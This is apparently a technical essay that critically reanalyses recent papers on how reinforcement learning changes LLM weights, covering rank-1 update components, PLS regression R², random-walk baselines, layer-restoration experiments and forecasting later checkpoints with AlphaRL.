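This is partial least squares (PLS) regression with a single component. Ordinary regression can't single out one set of weights when a table has more columns than rows, because infinitely many sets fit the data perfectly. PLS first combines the columns into a score that varies with the outcome, so it is popular in analytical chemistry, where thousands of correlated measurements may describe a few dozen samples. Chemists usually choose the number of components by leaving out one sample at a time and predicting it from the rest, as *Observation-Specific Uncertainty Modeling for Latent-Variable Regression in High-Dimensional Analytical Data* (2026) does. Cai and colleagues instead compute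 R² on the same checkpoints they used to fit the weights.

The R² averages 0.914 and comes close to 1 for some modules. MLP modules in the middle and late layers tend to have the highest values, and attention modules generally have lower ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that later layers are closer to the source of the reward signal, and that modules with a low R² respond more to noisy gradients than to rewards.

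Because u₁ always has length 1, the regression can only detect rotation. If an update grew tenfold along a fixed direction, which is the simplest kind of linear development, u₁ would never change. Every column of X would then be constant, and R² would be undefined. In practice, rounding error would make the columns vary a little, and step 2 would enlarge these variations until they counted as much as real ones. A high R² therefore doesn't show that u₁ turned far or that the component grew. (AlphaRL adds the missing magnitude before it uses the same regression to forecast.)

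Cai and colleagues also plot the paths of the u₁ vectors. They reduce each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then to two with t-SNE. The plots show what they call "smooth, nearly linear patterns", along which the checkpoints appear in training order.

These plots are illustrations and not evidence of linearity, because t-SNE doesn't preserve long distances, angles or straightness. It is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. A checkpoint's nearest neighbours are usually the ones just before and after it, so even a random walk can look like an orderly curve.

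Such plots leave a lot to interpretation, as a later paper from the same group shows. *Learning to Foresee* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of on-policy distillation, used t-SNE again and described the reinforcement learning paths as dispersed and irregular, this time comparing them with the smoother paths of distillation. Its models include the Qwen3-8B DAPO run from the first paper.

### The R² of pure noise

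Suppose that u₁ is unrelated to accuracy and that every entry of X is independent random noise. With 50 checkpoints, each column would still have a chance correlation with accuracy of about 0.14, positive or negative. PLS weights each column according to this correlation, so thousands of small chance correlations add up to a score that closely resembles accuracy.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation, which is not in Cai and colleagues' paper. Combining steps 3 and 4 gives

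$$z = XX^{\top}y .$$

The matrix XXᵀ has one row and one column per checkpoint. Each diagonal entry is a sum of d squares, which is about d. The other entries are sums of d products of unrelated numbers, so they have random signs and a typical size of √d. The score at checkpoint t is therefore d·yₜ plus an error of typical size √d‖y‖. Over all T checkpoints, the part that copies accuracy has a sum of squares of d²‖y‖², and the errors have one of Td‖y‖². This gives

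$$R^2\approx\frac{d^2}{d^2+Td}=\frac{d}{d+T}.$$

For 4,096 entries and 50 checkpoints, the result is 0.988. A plot of accuracy against the score would be almost a straight line, even though the vectors contain no information about accuracy.

The length of u₁ depends on the type of matrix. The table applies the formula to Qwen3-8B.

| Matrices | Entries in u₁ | R² of noise, 50 checkpoints | 200 checkpoints | 500 checkpoints |
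|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, value | 1,024 | 0.953 | 0.837 | 0.672 |
| Query, output, down | 4,096 | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.891 |
| Up, gate | 12,288 | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.961 |
| Average of all seven | – | 0.980 | 0.929 | 0.848 |

The published average of 0.914 lies within this range. With 250 checkpoints, noise would also average 0.914, but the match is probably accidental because real u₁ vectors are not independent noise. Cai and colleagues' poker run had roughly 200 checkpoints.

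Noise also reproduces the difference between module types. At 200 checkpoints, its average R² is 0.974 for the three MLP matrices and 0.895 for the four attention matrices, because two of the MLP matrices have longer output vectors. Noise doesn't reproduce the difference between early and late layers, since every layer has matrices of the same sizes. That difference needs another explanation, such as how far or how smoothly u₁ turns at different depths.

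Independent noise produces a high R², so the calculation also casts doubt on the idea that modules with a low R² receive noisier updates. R² is low only when many entries of u₁ move together in a way that doesn't follow accuracy, as they would with repeated sign flips or switches between nearly tied directions. All the columns of X would then contain almost the same sequence, and R² would be close to zero unless the jumps coincided with changes in accuracy.

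*A PRESS statistic for two-block partial least squares regression* (2013) warns that PLS overfits if it uses too many components, and names cross-validation as the common way to choose the number. Even one component can fit noise when d is far larger than T, because it has d weights.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, describe statistical inference for PLS as "either expensive, biased and discouraged, or absent". They propose two tests based on correlations in held-out data. One is a fast approximate t-test, and the other is a permutation test, which compares the correlation with its values when the outcomes are shuffled. The permutation test is exact only if the rows are independent, which successive checkpoints are not.

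### Two quantities that drift over time

Both u₁ and accuracy usually change gradually during training. Two quantities that drift over time can appear closely related even when they are unconnected, a problem statisticians call spurious regression.

Suppose each entry of u₁ follows its own random walk while accuracy rises in a straight line. XXᵀ has its largest entries for checkpoints that are close in time, so multiplying y by it mostly smooths the accuracies. Smoothing barely changes a straight line, so R² is about 0.99 with either 50 or 500 checkpoints. If the accuracies also scatter around their trend, the smooth score can't reproduce the scatter, and R² falls to roughly the trend's share of the variance. An average R² of 0.914 could therefore mean only that steady improvement makes up about nine-tenths of the variance in accuracy.

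Several checks can distinguish a real relation between u₁ and accuracy from these two effects. The table lists the result each check would give if u₁ and accuracy were unrelated.

| Check | Entries of u₁ are independent noise | Entries of u₁ follow random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the accuracies among the checkpoints and refit | R² stays as high as before | R² falls to a few percent |
| Leave out single checkpoints and predict them | Predictions stay near the average accuracy | Predictions are good, because neighbouring checkpoints remain in the fit |
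| Leave out the last third of the run and predict it | Predictions stay near the average accuracy | Predictions stay near the last accuracy in the fit |
| Remove the time trend by using changes between checkpoints, then leave out a block of them | No relation | No relation |
| Fit the weights on one run and predict a run with another random seed | Predictions barely change over the run | Predictions barely change over the run |

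Shuffling tests well for overfitting but can mislead about drift. It destroys the trend in accuracy, so even a random walk would pass, with a large drop in R². Leaving out single checkpoints has the same weakness. Leaving out the end of the run is a stricter test, because the fitted score has to keep moving in the right direction on checkpoints not used in the fit. Removing the trend is the strictest, because it tests whether u₁ also follows the fluctuations of accuracy around its general rise. Failing that test wouldn't prove that u₁ is irrelevant, since some of the fluctuations come from the random sampling of answers.

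The test on another seed checks whether different runs share the same direction. Two runs could each have a real link between u₁ and accuracy but use different directions, in which case the test would fail. If it succeeds, the result would be hard to explain by overfitting.

Models trained by other methods could also serve as controls if each has a similar series of checkpoints and a similar rise in accuracy. Cai and colleagues report that neither SFT nor distillation showed linear dynamics, which would count against the noise explanation. But their distillation example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek released only as a finished model, so there are no intermediate checkpoints to fit. Their SFT run could provide a comparison, but the regression plots in their appendix are for DAPO.

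### Restoring modules in order of R²

Cai and colleagues test whether R² identifies the important modules. They rank all modules from the highest R² to the lowest and select about a third of them at a time, moving down the ranking in steps of about one-seventh. For each selection, they add the rescaled leading components of those modules to the starting model and leave the other modules unchanged. Accuracy gradually declines as the R² of the selected modules falls. They conclude that R² "effectively quantifies the functional role" of a module's update.

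Intervening on the model and measuring the result gives much stronger evidence than a correlation. The intervention shows that modules at the top of the ranking restore more accuracy than those at the bottom, but their closer link with accuracy during training may not be the reason, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

The first of these is matrix type. If the ranking partly follows the noise formula, the up and gate matrices come first and the key and value matrices last. MLP matrices are also larger. In Qwen3-8B, the three MLP matrices in a layer hold 78 percent of its weights, and an up matrix has 12 times as many weights as a key matrix. If training changed every weight by the same average amount, the up matrix's update would have about 3.5 times the norm of the key matrix's update. The rescaling preserves this difference, and Cai and colleagues' experiments show that a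 larger component restores more accuracy, at least up to a point.

R² is also higher in the middle and late layers. Selecting the top-ranked modules may work well because many of them are in neighbouring layers that work together, regardless of their R².

The selections may also differ in size. In a model with 252 modules, a selection of one-third contains 84 modules, and a step of one-seventh is 36. The plot has seven selections, and with steps of 36, the seventh would start at module 217 and contain only 36 modules. Either the steps were shorter than one-seventh of the modules, or the last selections were smaller, which would lower their accuracy simply because they contained fewer modules.

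A fairer test would compare modules of the same type from the same range of layers. It would restore the half with the higher R², then the half with the lower R², and give both sets of components the same total norm. Repeating the test with modules ranked by update norm or by the length of u₁ would show whether R² adds anything to these simpler measures.

### Restoring blocks of layers

*Learning to Foresee* selects modules by position rather than by R². It uses Qwen3-8B-Base, trained by either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. For each layer, it restores the updates to only the MLP or only the attention modules in that layer and up to eight layers on either side, then measures accuracy on MATH-500. These are the full updates at their natural size, so the result doesn't depend on the rescaling factor α, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the leading component.

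MLP updates restored more accuracy than attention updates. For both kinds of module, updates in the middle blocks of the network restored more accuracy than those near the bottom or top.

Accuracy is lower near the bottom partly because the blocks there have fewer layers. A complete block has 17 layers, but a block centred on the first layer has only nine, because there are no layers below it. If all 36 layers contributed equally, accuracy would rise until the block centred on layer 9 and then stay level. Block size does not explain the decline towards the top, because the last block covers layers 20 to 36 and is complete.

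The size of the update doesn't explain the peak either, because the reinforcement learning updates were larger in the bottom and top layers than in the middle, yet restored less accuracy there. The evidence for the middle layers is therefore considerably better than the evidence for MLP over attention modules, because the MLP modules restored more accuracy but also have 3.6 times as many weights. The peak's location is still coarse, since each complete block covers almost half the network.

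The middle layers restored the most accuracy, which also fits poorly with Cai and colleagues' suggestion that later modules learn more about reasoning because they are closer to the reward. The reward signal passes back through the whole network at every training step. If closeness to the reward were decisive, the top layers should have restored the most.

Updates to the embeddings, which turn each token into its first vector, seem to matter very little for accuracy. When the researchers put the starting model's embeddings back into the trained models, accuracy on MATH-500 and the 2026 AIME competition hardly changed, so the trained models don't need their updated embeddings. But the embeddings probably changed very little in the first place, because at a learning rate of one millionth, an entry can move by only about 0.001 in a thousand steps. The paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.94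 between the token embeddings of Qwen3-8B-Base and its DAPO version, which would require each vector to change by about a third of its length. That figure more likely describes vectors from deeper in the network.

### Exchanging and freezing layers in vision-language models

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, looked for the source of the reasoning gain in models that answer questions about images. They studied three published training recipes that apply SFT and then reinforcement learning. They divided the 28 layers into early, middle and late thirds and concluded that the gain depends on the middle and late layers.

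To find where the model reasons before any of this training, they first skipped one layer at a time and measured accuracy on text-only mathematics problems. Skipping late layers reduced accuracy the most. However, they limited answers to 128 tokens, which is too short for many worked solutions, so this test may mostly reflect short calculations and how the model states its answers.

Next, they built hybrid models by replacing some thirds of the SFT model with the corresponding thirds of the model after reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores on MATH-500 without images, in percent.

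| Thirds taken from the model after reinforcement learning | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 60 | 81 |
| Early | 73 | 79 | 85 |
| Middle | 80 | 56 | 86 |
| Late | 73 | 64 | 84 |
| Early and middle | 78 | 64 | 84 |
| Early and late | 73 | 72 | 88 |
| Middle and late | 81 | 61 | 85 |
| All | 78 | 62 | 88 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the combination of middle and late layers improved on the SFT model in all three recipes. But in two of the recipes, reinforcement learning raised the score by 0 and 2 points, so there was almost no gain to locate. In ReVisual-R1, it raised the score by 7 points. Each third of the layers produced 3 to 5 points on its own, and the early and late thirds together produced all 7. The gain seems to be spread across the network, with parts that can replace one another.

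The differences are also small compared with the likely error. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test problems and a standard error of 3 to 5 points. However, the MMR1 hybrid with only the early third beats both of the models it came from by at least 17 points. Something other than reasoning skill, such as the format of the answers, probably affects this score.

Li and colleagues also measured whether a model solves a problem both from the image and from a written description of it. On this measure, reinforcement learning improved all three recipes, by 6, 8 and 3 points. The middle third of the layers alone gave gains of 3, 6 and 4 points, the late third 3, 4 and 2, and the early third 2, 10 and 0. Gains from the middle and late thirds were more consistent than those from the early third, but early and middle layers together did about as well as middle and late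 layers together.

Their final experiment repeated the reinforcement learning stage of OpenMMReasoner with one third of the layers frozen, so training could not change them. This tests whether the model can learn without changing those layers. Unlike removing an update after training, freezing layers lets the others compensate as they learn.

| Model | Text-only mathematics | Problem solved from both image and description | MathVerse |
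|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26 | 21 | 37.0 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 34 | 29 | 37.8 |
| Early third frozen | 36 | 31 | 34.5 |
| Middle third frozen | 38 | 29 | 35.7 |
| Late third frozen | 34 | 27 | 35.0 |

Li and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that freezing the late layers "eliminates improvements". With the late third frozen, the model kept the whole gain in text-only mathematics and 6 of the 8 points gained on the measure that combines images and descriptions. Its score on MathVerse, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, fell below the starting level, but it fell further with the early layers frozen. On these figures, no third of the network is necessary for the gain in text-only mathematics.

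The scores before reinforcement learning are also puzzling. The SFT model solves 26 percent of the text-only problems here and 78 percent in the experiment with hybrids, although both experiments use the same recipe. The experiments must have differed in their checkpoints, prompts or limits on answer length, so only comparisons within each experiment are safe.

### Where the studies agree

The studies agree most about the middle layers. Restoring the updates there gives the largest gains in Qwen3-8B, and exchanging the middle third improves the visual models on the measure that combines images and descriptions. Cai and colleagues' R² also tends to be high in the middle layers, but this is weaker evidence because of the problems with the regression. The evidence for the MLP modules comes from a single research group, and in both of its experiments, the modules that restored more accuracy were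 probably also larger.

The studies disagree about the late layers. Cai and colleagues' R² is high there, and Li and colleagues consider these layers essential. But in Qwen3-8B the late layers restore less accuracy than the middle ones, and the visual model learned text-only mathematics just as well with the last third of its layers frozen. Decugis and colleagues' GRPO model benefited from resets of its last four layers, which also counts against a general need for late updates.

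Even the result for the middle layers may reflect the starting model more than reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Foresee*, the accuracy curves for reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation have nearly the same shape, although the two methods distribute their updates differently across the layers. Almost any helpful change to this model may have its greatest effect in the middle layers.

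## Testing whether training moves in a straight line

Cai and colleagues' regression relates u₁ to accuracy, so it doesn't test whether the weights move in a straight line during training. Two other groups fitted lines against the training step and found good fits, but a third group reports that the leading component does not evolve linearly. These groups measured different quantities, so their results may not conflict. The good fits also may not be strong evidence of straight-line movement, because a path that keeps changing direction at random can produce similar ones.

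### Single weights and token probabilities

In *Not All Steps are Informative*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems. They sampled 0.1 percent of the weights in each layer and fitted a line to each weight's value as a function of training step. Excluding weights that hardly changed at bfloat16 precision, more than 80 percent of the sampled weights had an R² above 0.7.

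A later version of the paper covers 12 reinforcement learning runs, with three algorithms and models of up to 32 billion parameters. The median R² lies between 0.73 and 0.87, and 70 to 82 percent of the weights have an R² above 0.7. Wang and colleagues first attributed this linearity to the Adam optimizer, whose step size depends on how steady a gradient is rather than how large it is. However, a run with plain gradient descent gave a median of 0.81, so Adam can't be essential.

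They found the same pattern in the model's outputs. The starting model wrote 64 answers to each problem of the 2024 AIME competition. They then computed the log-probability that every later checkpoint assigned to each token in these answers. The median R² against training step was between 0.73 and 0.84. The log-probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" changed a lot and almost linearly, while those of tokens inside calculations barely changed.

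A transformer is far from linear, so this needs an explanation. Suppose that both the matrix and the input of one layer change in proportion to the step t, by tA and tb. The output is then

$$(W_0+tA)(x_0+tb)=W_0x_0+t\,(Ax_0+W_0b)+t^2Ab .$$

The last term is a product of two small changes, and Wang and colleagues found it negligible in practice. For small updates, the outputs are therefore nearly linear functions of the weights. They move in a nearly straight line if the weights move in a straight line, but can change direction when the weights do.

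### One coefficient per matrix

Wei and colleagues fitted a line to a different quantity, the coefficient cₜ of each update along the trajectory direction D (procedure B). For most matrices of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the line had an R² above 0.98 over the 500 training steps. In their example, the gate matrix of layer 14, D accounts for 81.4 percent of what they call the variance within the top five directions. The other four directions account for the remaining 18.6 percent, and their coefficients change irregularly.

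They take an R² of 0.98 as a sign of greater regularity than Wang and colleagues found in single weights. But cₜ is a weighted sum of millions of weights, so much of the irregularity in single weights averages out. The SVD also computes D after the run has finished, as the direction that captures the most movement. Both effects would raise R² even if the weights did not tend to keep moving the same way.

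### What a random walk looks like

Each step of a random walk goes in a direction independent of the steps before it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that such a walk looks low-dimensional under principal component analysis. With many steps and far more dimensions than steps, the k-th component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component accounts for 61 percent, and the walk's coordinate along it follows half a cosine wave. Momentum in the optimizer doesn't change these shares in the limit of a long walk.

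Their result is for centred data, whereas Wei and colleagues measure every update from the starting model and do not subtract the average. The corresponding baseline, which neither paper contains, takes only a short calculation. Assume that:

- the steps are independent and have no preferred direction;
- they all have the same expected squared length, a²;
- they spread over far more dimensions than there are steps;
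- the checkpoints are evenly spaced.

Independent steps are almost perpendicular, so only the steps that two updates share contribute to their dot product. The entries of the Gram matrix are therefore

$$G_{st}=a^2\min(s,t).$$

For a long run of T steps, the k-th eigenvector of this matrix has the shape sin((2k − 1)πt/2T), and its eigenvalue is proportional to 1/(2k − 1)². Dividing by the sum of the eigenvalues gives the energy shares

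$$\frac{8}{\pi^2(2k-1)^2}=81.1\%,\ 9.0\%,\ 3.2\%,\ 1.7\%,\ 1.0\%,\ \dots$$

The first direction holds 81.1 percent of all the energy and 84.5 percent of the energy in the top five directions. Its coefficient follows sin(πt/2T), a quarter of a sine wave that rises throughout the run and flattens towards the end. A straight line fits this curve with an R² of 0.958.

A single weight in the same walk follows a line much less closely. Fitting a line to each of many one-dimensional random walks gives a median R² of about 0.43, with about a quarter of the walks above 0.7. A walk can therefore produce a mediocre fit for single weights and an excellent one for the coefficient without any drift, meaning a tendency to keep moving in the same direction.

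### Which results exceed the baseline

Wei and colleagues compared the real updates with D estimated from the whole run and with D estimated from only the first 75 steps. A random walk would give a predictable result in both cases. When D comes from the first 75 steps, every later step of a random walk is almost perpendicular to it, so the cosine between D and the update at step t falls as 0.90 × √(75/t).

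| Quantity | Published value | Random walk without drift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of D among the top five directions, one gate matrix | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| R² of the coefficient against step, most matrices | above 0.98 | 0.958 |
| Cosine of the update with D from the whole run, step 100 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The same, about step 400 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Cosine of the update with D from the first 75 steps, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
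| The same, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Median R² of single weights, reinforcement learning | 0.73–0.87 | 0.43 |
| Median R² of single weights, SFT | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Median R² of token log-probabilities, reinforcement learning | 0.73–0.84 | 0.43 |

The 81.4 percent is slightly less than a random walk would give, so it isn't evidence of a straight path. This comparison assumes that the percentage is a share of energy, as the uncentred SVD suggests. If Wei and colleagues subtracted each coefficient's mean before computing its variance, a random walk would give 52 percent, and their example would be well above that.

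The cosines don't exceed the baseline either. A random walk with a constant step size also produces a cosine that starts low, peaks about three-quarters of the way through the run and then declines, so the low value at step 100 can be explained without assuming that early updates were noisier.

The cosines for the early direction are harder to reconcile with a straight path. If the weights kept moving along one line, D from the first 75 steps would fit the later updates at least as well as the early ones. Its cosine instead fell by half between steps 100 and 500. The predicted update, meanwhile, grew to 2.70 times the norm of the real one. At step 500, the model had therefore moved only about 0.35/2.70, or 13 percent, as far along D as the fitted line predicted. The equivalent figure for a random walk is 14 percent. (These are ratios of averages over matrices, and the norm figures deserve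 some caution because those for the reconstruction don't fit the cosines.)

The R² of more than 0.98 exceeds the baseline. Adding a constant drift to the random walk raises R² to 0.98 once the drift supplies about 30 percent of the final update's energy, so the other 70 percent could still come from random movement. But that much drift would also raise the share of D among the top five directions to 88 percent and the cosine at step 500 to 0.41, both higher than the published values.

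Steps that lengthen during the run could also raise R². If the squared length of a step grows in proportion to the step number, a walk without drift gives an R² of 0.981, and D holds 81 percent of the energy in the top five directions. Both are close to what Wei and colleagues found. A gradual increase in the learning rate could lengthen the steps, and rounding could hide early changes and so make the steps seem to lengthen. But this walk would also lower the cosine at step 500 to 0.13, so it doesn't fit all the results either.

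I don't think any of these simple paths explains the whole set. The R² value suggests some drift in most of this model's matrices, but the cosines make strong drift unlikely.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps and analysed stretches of 1,500 steps. Most principal components explained about as much variance as they would in a random walk, but the first explained far more, especially near the end of training. They interpret this as a random walk with a large drift.

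### The effect of leaving out unchanged weights

Individual weights in Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs seem to exceed the baseline easily, but excluding the unchanged weights biases the analysis towards straight paths. A weight that wanders back and forth near its starting value may never cross a rounding threshold, in which case the checkpoints show no change and the analysis excludes it, while keeping any weight that happens to move far in one direction.

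This selection could raise the median R² from 0.43 to roughly 0.8 if all the weights followed random walks and the analysis kept only the fifth that ended up farthest from where they started. Keeping a fifth is realistic, since Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found about 80 percent of the weights unchanged in a DAPO run. The estimate is rough because the rounding threshold also depends on a weight's size, but it falls within the range that Wang and colleagues report.

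SFT gave a median R² of 0.426, with 25.9 percent of the weights above 0.7, almost exactly as expected from random walks without selection. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning to a real difference in how the weights move. But their SFT run used a learning rate of one thousandth, compared with one millionth in most of the reinforcement learning runs. Rounding would have hidden far fewer of the SFT run's weight changes, so the selection would have been much weaker. Repeating the analysis on 32-bit weights, with no weights excluded, would show how much of the gap remains.

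They also propose that noise makes training more linear by suppressing everything except a stable underlying trend. To test this, they reversed the sign of the SFT loss for randomly chosen tokens. As they added more noise, the median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582 and then fell. This is consistent with their proposal, but reversing signs also weakens the average gradient and slows learning. If ordinary SFT improves quickly and then wanders, slower learning would stretch the period of steady improvement over more of the run and raise R². Comparing the runs at equal loss would help separate these explanations.

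The token probabilities are better evidence of drift because rounding does not determine which tokens enter the analysis. If the weights followed a random walk, the log-probability of each token would too, and the median R² would typically be about 0.43. All the tokens depend on the same weights, so many of them could look linear by chance in a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain medians above 0.7 in all 12 runs.

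A model's outputs can drift steadily even when its weights move mostly at random. A drift with little of the update's energy can account for most of the change in the outputs if most of the random movement is in directions that hardly affect them. The energy share of D would then be a poor measure of how steadily the model's behaviour changes.

### Whether the leading component evolves linearly

In *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the leading component of each checkpoint's update evolves linearly, a question that Wei and colleagues' results leave open. They fitted lines to the first 10 checkpoints and used them to predict this component at the next five. In four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, more than half of the parameters had an R² below zero on the later checkpoints, and some had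 an R² below −0.5.

R² can be negative here because the checkpoints it covers were not part of the fit. On new data,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2},$$

where yₜ is the real value, ŷₜ the prediction and ȳ the average of the real values at the five later checkpoints. A negative value means that this average, which is only known afterwards, would have been a better guess than the line.

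A positive R² is hard to achieve over five neighbouring checkpoints, because a slowly changing value stays close to its average over such a short span. For example, a parameter might follow a straight line with independent noise at every checkpoint. If the noise is strong enough to make the expected prediction error equal to the spread of the later values, the line still fits the first 10 checkpoints with an R² of about 0.84. A negative R² on later checkpoints can therefore occur even when the underlying trend is linear.

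A random walk would do much worse. The expected squared error of the extrapolated line would be more than six times the expected spread of the five later values, so most parameters would have a clearly negative R². "More than half" is too vague to distinguish a noisy line from a random walk, and the full distribution would be more useful.

This result and the R² of 0.98 can both hold for the same run. Chen and colleagues predicted new checkpoints, while Wei and colleagues described checkpoints they had already used. The two papers also tracked different quantities. In the two-checkpoint example with diagonal matrices, the coefficient of D roughly doubled while the leading component switched to a perpendicular direction.

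The finding conflicts with Cai and colleagues' claim of "Rank-1 Linear Dynamics" if that claim means that the component itself moves in a straight line, but not with the weaker claim that u₁ tracks accuracy. Some of the apparent nonlinearity may also be an artifact. Chen and colleagues don't mention aligning the signs of the singular vectors or state whether this test used LoRA or full training. If it used full training, their learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would let rounding in the saved checkpoints hide small changes for about twice as long as in Wei and colleagues' runs.

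Another of their measurements suggests that training has some preferred directions. Early in training, the largest singular value of the update grew relative to the sum of all its singular values, and the rise was steeper with LoRA. In a random walk whose steps have no structure, all the singular values would grow together and the ratio would stay roughly constant. A direction that recurs from step to step would gradually stand out, as a direction shared by many tokens does in a summed gradient. For full training, part of the rise could come from rounding errors that shrink relative to the update as it grows.

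### What the reconstructed checkpoints add

The checkpoints that Wei and colleagues rebuilt from D also kept nearly all the accuracy gain on MATH. Full training raised accuracy from 48.2 to 71.5 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 64.0 to 85.5 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 73.9 to 88.5 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model.

This is less surprising late in the run than the term "rank-1" suggests. A cosine of 0.91 between the update and its projection means the projection keeps 0.91², or about 83 percent, of the update's energy. A random walk would keep 81 percent at the last step. The experiment therefore tests whether a model still works after losing less than a fifth of its update's energy. But Cai and colleagues' leading component held only 3.7 percent of the update's energy in the DAPO run, so it was far from obvious that it could restore the gain,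 even when enlarged.

Step 100 is a harder test, because at a cosine of 0.50 the rebuilt update keeps only a quarter of the energy. But D comes from the whole run and points largely towards the final weights, so the rebuilt model lies a short way along the line from the starting model to the fully trained one. If it is as accurate as the real checkpoint, the final update works at reduced strength, but training may still have taken an indirect route.

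A simple control would interpolate linearly between W₀ and W₅₀₀ and measure accuracy along the way. If the interpolated models did as well as the rebuilt ones, the SVD would add nothing to the explanation. Another control would remove a random part of the final update with the same energy as the part that the projection discards. If accuracy still held, the reconstruction could succeed even if the discarded part were not noise.

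### Separating drift from wandering

The most direct test compares weight changes over periods of training that do not overlap, such as steps 0 to 100 and steps 100 to 200. The cosine between two of these changes is 1 if the weights move in a straight line and close to 0 if they follow a random walk. Updates measured from W₀ can't be used for this test because they share their early steps.

Even small cosines matter here. If n periods of equal length contain the same constant drift and independent noise, and the average cosine between them is ρ, the drift's share of the total update's energy is

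$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With five periods, an average cosine of only 0.08 means drift makes up 30 percent of the total. Two random changes to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, so 0.08 would be easy to detect even if the real noise occupied far fewer dimensions. If the cosines fall as the periods get farther apart, that would indicate a path that bends gradually.

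Adjacent periods need a gap between them. The optimizer's momentum carries over from one period to the next and raises the cosine. Rounding lowers it, because the error in a shared checkpoint enters one change with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. Leaving out a few dozen steps between periods reduces the effect of momentum and avoids a shared checkpoint.

A second test builds a random walk from the run's own steps. It divides training into blocks of perhaps 25 steps, multiplies the change in each block by +1 or −1 at random, and adds up the results. This keeps the size of each block's change and most short-term correlations, but destroys any consistent direction across blocks. Repeating the SVD on many such paths gives a baseline for the share of D and for R² that doesn't assume equal steps. The test takes little compute because it needs only the dot products between the blocks'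 changes.

Training twice from the same starting model with different random seeds would show whether the drift comes from the task or is specific to one run. If it comes from the task, the two runs' updates should have a clearly positive cosine. If each run instead drifts steadily in its own direction, the cosines between updates from different periods would be high within a run but low between runs.

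Predictions of later weights also need a baseline. The natural one is that the weights stay where they were at the last observed checkpoint, which is the best possible forecast for a random walk. A fitted line should have to beat this forecast on checkpoints outside the fit, for both the coefficient and the full matrix.

Wei and colleagues do not report that comparison, but their averages suggest how the line would fare. Taking the norm of the real update at step 500 as 1, the distance between the predicted and the real weights is

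$$\sqrt{1+2.70^2-2\times2.70\times0.35}\approx2.5 .$$

The prediction is about two and a half times as far from the real weights as the starting model, which is at a distance of 1. The predicted model still solved about as many MATH problems as the real one, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the weights followed a straight line.

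## Forecasting later checkpoints from early ones

A straight line can fit the checkpoints of a random walk very well, but no forecast of the walk's later checkpoints can beat using the last observed one as the prediction. Forecasting is therefore a stricter test than fitting. A good forecast could also replace most of an expensive training run.

Researchers usually judge a forecast by how accurate the predicted model is, rather than by how close its weights are to the real ones, and these measures can give different results. Suppose the update after t steps consists of a steady drift of length dt and random noise of length s√t. Multiplying the update by k to forecast step kt gives the correct drift, kdt, but noise of length ks√t. The real noise at that step would be s√(kt), so the forecast's noise is √k times too large. It is 2.6 times too large for a jump from step 75 to step 500, and 4.5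 times too large for a jump from step 50 to step 1,000. Such a forecast can miss the real weights badly and still produce an accurate model, as long as the model tolerates the extra noise.

### AlphaRL

AlphaRL, the method of Cai and colleagues, forecasts the leading component of each matrix's update:

1. Train normally for part of the schedule, for example 40 percent, and measure the accuracy of the checkpoints on MATH-500.
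2. Divide each accuracy by that of the fully trained model, which gives the relative accuracy y.
3. For each matrix and checkpoint, compute the scaled output vector ασ₁u₁.
4. For each matrix, fit y to these vectors with a one-component PLS regression.
5. Set the target to y = 1 and invert the regression to find a vector that corresponds to it.
6. Combine this vector with an input direction v₁ to form a rank-1 update, and add it to the starting matrix.

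The regression in step 4 reduces each vector to a score z and predicts y = az + b, so the target score is z* = (1 − b)/a. Infinitely many vectors have this score. Cai and colleagues don't specify which one they take, but the usual choice is

$$x^*_j=\bar x_j+p_j z^* ,$$

where x̄ⱼ is the average of the vector's j-th entry over the checkpoints and pⱼ is the slope of that entry against z. Accuracy then takes the place of the training step as a clock. Each entry moves along a straight line as accuracy rises, and AlphaRL reads off where the line will be at the final accuracy.

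The extrapolation is quite short when measured by accuracy gained. In the DAPO run from Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy on MATH-500 was 62.25 percent after 5 percent of training, 77.60 percent after 40 percent of training, and 80.95 percent at the end. The last 60 percent of training therefore added 3.35 points, about a fifth of the 15.35 points gained between the two earlier checkpoints.

The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks for forecasts made at 40 percent of training. The last column divides the forecast's improvement by the improvement from the rest of the run.

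| Run | At 40% of training | AlphaRL forecast | End of training | Share of the remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 | 99% |
| GRPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 45.30 | 49.42 | 51.52 | 66% |
| RLOO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.44 | 48.52 | 50.82 | 47% |
| DAPO, Qwen3-14B-Base | 54.56 | 59.18 | 60.87 | 73% |
| DAPO, GLM-4-9B | 53.92 | 58.89 | 59.98 | 82% |
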